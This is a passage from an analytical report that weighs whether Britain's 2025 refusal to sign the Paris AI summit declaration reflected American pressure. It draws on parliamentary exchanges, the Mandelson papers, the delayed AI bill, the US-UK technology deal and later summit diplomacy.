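Opposition parties put little pressure on the government over its refusal to sign. In the Lords exchange of 29 April, only two members raised the declaration, the Liberal Democrats Clement-Jones and Kramer. Viscount Camrose, speaking for the Conservatives, asked only about the scope, timing and purpose of the AI bill, according to Parallel Parliament. The most direct Conservative challenge came from the Earl of Effingham in July, five months after the summit.

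Several peers treated the Paris summit mainly as another reason to ask about domestic law. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who had long wanted AI legislation, asked that week whether it was "not over time" for a bill, according to his website. This priority was sensible, since a bill, unlike the non-binding declaration, could bind AI companies. But ministers therefore faced only occasional questions about the refusal, and could answer them with a standard line or a promise to reply in writing.

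No parliamentary committee appears to have held an inquiry into the decision. The Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Narayan in February 2026, but nobody asked him why Britain had refused to sign in Paris. The closest question came from Lord Rook, who mentioned rumours that Britain's pursuit of a technology deal with the United States was weakening its links with other countries, and asked whether Britain was attaching itself more strongly to Washington. Narayan called the United States "a very key ally" but said he had also met Australian, French and Norwegian ministers in India.

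## Whether Britain was following Washington: the evidence to December 2026

The charge that Britain followed Washington can mean three things. The Americans may have asked Britain not to sign. Ministers may have refused without being asked, to please the new administration or at least to avoid annoying it. Or British policy may have already moved to a similar position, in which case Britain would probably have refused whoever was in the White House.

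Each claim needs different evidence. An American request would normally leave a trace, such as a note of a phone call, a diplomatic telegram or an official willing to describe it. A wish to please Washington would show up in the advice ministers received before 11 February 2025 or, less conclusively, in other concessions around the same time. The best evidence that Britain had its own reasons would be its proposed changes to the declaration, especially if officials sent them to the French before the American position was clear. Policy documents from before Trump took office, such as the AI Opportunities Action Plan, also help, but show only a general preference for light regulation.

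The British government could have wanted to please Washington and also had real doubts about the text. If it already disliked the declaration, it had little reason to irritate an ally by signing it.

### The renamed institute and Kyle's Munich speech

On 14 February 2025, three days after the refusal, Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. According to DSIT's announcement, the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud or child sexual abuse. It would also set up a team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change.

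The new remit left out the subjects most likely to cause a quarrel with Washington, since Vance had complained in Paris about ideological bias and censorship. Dropping the word "safety" probably did no harm in Washington either. But Britain was not copying an American name, because the US government kept "safety" in the title of its own AI institute until June.

The change also makes Number 10's stated reason for refusing to sign more believable. Ministers are unlikely to have planned a new name, team and remit in three days, so they were probably already treating AI risk mainly as a security problem when they rejected the declaration. American influence is still possible, because Trump had won the election three months earlier and officials had time to adjust.

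The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in July 2026 that the institute still tested the most powerful models before release, and that it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models that year. In February 2025 an anonymous Labour MP had feared a loss of access, but this had still not happened.

Peter Mandelson, whom Starmer had appointed ambassador to Washington, was about to start the job when he exchanged emails with Kyle about the Munich speech on 8 February 2025. He advised Kyle to put more positive language about AI before the security material, and Kyle agreed. The second volume of the UK Government's *Part of a Return to an Address* (2026), published in June, lists the emails. The House of Commons had demanded the government's papers on Mandelson that February, after Starmer dismissed him over his relationship with the sex offender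 Jeffrey Epstein. The Financial Times reported the email exchange, according to a summary on a listings website, AI Directory's *UK minister Peter Kyle softened AI speech language after advice*.

The advice shows that, three days before Britain refused to sign, the incoming ambassador could influence how the technology secretary talked about AI. It was advice about a speech, however, and does not show what either man thought of the declaration.

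Mandelson may have had Washington in mind, but he already saw AI mainly as an economic opportunity. In September 2024, two months before Trump's election, he wrote to Lord Vallance that Britain had started well in AI but that he was "less convinced we will finish sufficiently ahead". He blamed the shortage of really big British companies.

Mandelson's advice affected the tone and order of Kyle's Munich speech, but Kyle did not remove the warnings and still raised one of the gravest risks. His remark about a "catastrophic" loss of control comes from that speech, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy*.

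### What the Mandelson papers can show

The second volume's contents list has nine items dated between 8 and 14 February 2025. Apart from the emails with Kyle, they are:

- three exchanges involving Ailsa Terry, Starmer's private secretary for foreign affairs, or her office, on 8 and 10 February;
- an email to Morgan McSweeney, Starmer's chief of staff, on 11 February;
- emails with Oliver Robbins, the most senior official at the Foreign Office, on the same day;
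- emails with Jonathan Powell, the national security adviser, on 12 February;
- a further exchange that day with Terry and an embassy official who dealt with trade;
- a letter to David Lammy, the foreign secretary, on 14 February.

No title mentions the declaration or the summit, but this means little because the titles give only names and dates. One of the exchanges of 10 February, the day before the refusal, included a letter to Lammy about American tariffs on steel and aluminium. Ministers therefore had a much bigger dispute with Washington that week than one over a non-binding statement on AI. This gave them a motive to avoid unnecessary arguments, though it does not show that they acted on it.

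The third volume, which the UK Government released on 26 November 2026, lists no documents from that week.

Even a complete reading of the emails could not settle the matter, because the government collected them in response to a Commons request about Mandelson. Officials searched mainly for his direct communications with ministers, senior advisers and top civil servants, and for minutes of meetings in which he was a main participant. Messages between DSIT and the French negotiators fall outside that search unless he was involved. The government also left out diplomatic telegrams, briefing materials and press lines. A telegram would be an obvious place to find an American request, and a briefing paper might explain why ministers refused to sign.

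The remaining gaps are harder to assess. Mandelson declined to provide information from his personal phone. The government is holding back some documents until publishing them would no longer prejudice a police investigation, and plans a final publication later. It also sent more than 300 documents to Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which agreed redactions where publication would harm national security or international relations. An American request to Britain could easily be redacted to protect international relations.

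The papers neither confirm nor rule out the claim that Washington asked Britain not to sign. Politico's report of 10 February does not settle it either, since a private request could have come earlier.

The papers are more useful on what Britain wanted from the United States. On 26 February, fifteen days after the refusal and the day before Starmer met Trump in Washington, Mandelson sent Number 10 "a further explainer" of a proposed US-UK technology partnership. The word "further" implies that Starmer's advisers already knew about the idea. On 7 March he forwarded Kyle an account of the previous day's meetings about the partnership and added, "We are making progress", according to the emails published by the UK Government. Redactions hide almost everything else about the meetings.

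If ministers were already considering the partnership on 11 February, they had a specific reason to stay on good terms with the administration. But the emails show only that the plan was well advanced two weeks later, and do not connect it to the declaration.

### The AI bill and the Technology Prosperity Deal

The delay to the AI bill is a better test of American influence than the declaration, because a binding law could impose costs on American companies. In Paris, Vance had warned foreign governments against imposing such costs.

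In late February 2025 The Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the AI bill partly to align with the Trump administration. The government had expected to publish it before Christmas, but the sources now expected it in the summer. A government spokesperson said the government remained committed to legislation and was still refining its proposals, but did not address the alleged reason for the delay.

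These sources are closer to the government than the outside commentators who suspected the same motive for the refusal in Paris. Their account makes it more likely that ministers were weighing American reactions in their AI decisions that month. But the bill was already late before Trump returned to office, and businesses and growth-minded ministers had their own reasons to want lighter rules. The summer also passed without a bill, and City AM noted that ministers had repeated the promise at London Tech Week in June but had not even published a consultation a year into Labour's term. A wish to avoid trouble with Trump may have lengthened the delay, but it does not explain why the government had produced so little by January 2025.

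Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. It is a memorandum of understanding on AI, civil nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technologies. The AI section provides for cooperation between the AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, and commits both governments to promoting policies that favour innovation.

Mandelson had pressed hard for the technology partnership. Cole (2026) reported in *Peter Mandelson advised UK PM to pile praise on Trump, emails show* that he wrote to Starmer on 21 July that it was "vital" to use Trump's visit to Scotland that month to make progress on the deal. He suggested that Starmer mention the passage of Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", a package of tax and spending measures, as a landmark. Starmer dismissed Mandelson a week before the deal was signed. In a farewell email, Mandelson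 singled out the partnership as a source of personal pride.

In *UK Government must disclose Mandelson’s role in UK-US tech deal* (2026), the legal campaign group Foxglove called on the government to disclose Mandelson's part in the deal. Foxglove said that not doing so would reinforce the impression that the government was "far too happy to have its priorities set by President Trump". Mandelson kept a shareholding in Global Counsel, the lobbying firm he had co-founded, until February 2026. The shareholding raises a fair question about his interest in a technology deal, but it has no obvious bearing on the Paris declaration.

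The July letter shows that flattering Trump was an accepted part of British diplomacy by the summer of 2025. Refusing to sign the declaration would fit that approach well, because it did Britain very little harm. But it is risky to assume that Britain had the same motives in February, when the administration was three weeks old and Mandelson had barely started work.

Britain did not give way on everything. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Washington had suspended the deal because it was frustrated with the lack of progress on wider trade issues, including British food standards and the tax on large digital companies. The two governments also differed on China. According to Cole, a Global Counsel employee warned Mandelson in notes written for him in August 2025 that "pure hostility towards China" did not fit the government's attempt to improve relations with Beijing. Mandelson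 agreed to soften the language in his speech.

Overall, the government seems to have made gestures towards Washington that required little sacrifice and resisted those that required more. The refusal in Paris could have been one of the easier gestures. The friction over trade and China does count against the broader idea that Britain simply adopted American positions.

### New Delhi and the Manchester Compact

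Britain and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. It was vague, as was the Paris declaration that both had refused to sign a year earlier.

One would expect this pattern if Britain was following the United States, but two summits are limited evidence, and Britain changed its technology secretary and AI minister between them. A text that Britain's European allies supported and Washington opposed would be a better test.

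British policy shifted again after Starmer stood down in July 2026. On 30 November his successor, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. In the speech, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to secure a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

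In a clear change from February 2025, Britain is now asking other governments to join an international statement on AI, and has put the control of advanced systems at its centre.

The proposal is still consistent with the complaint Britain made in Paris. A compact on disclosure and independent checks could give the "practical clarity" the government said it wanted, if the final text specifies who must do what. But Burnham was not prime minister in 2025, so the speech cannot show that Starmer's ministers refused for that reason.

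Less has changed on domestic law. Britain still had no AI bill at the start of December 2026, almost two and a half years after Labour's election victory. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated bill in September. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Putting those principles first could give Washington considerable influence over when Britain legislates, because the United States belongs to the G20 and is home to most of the leading AI companies.
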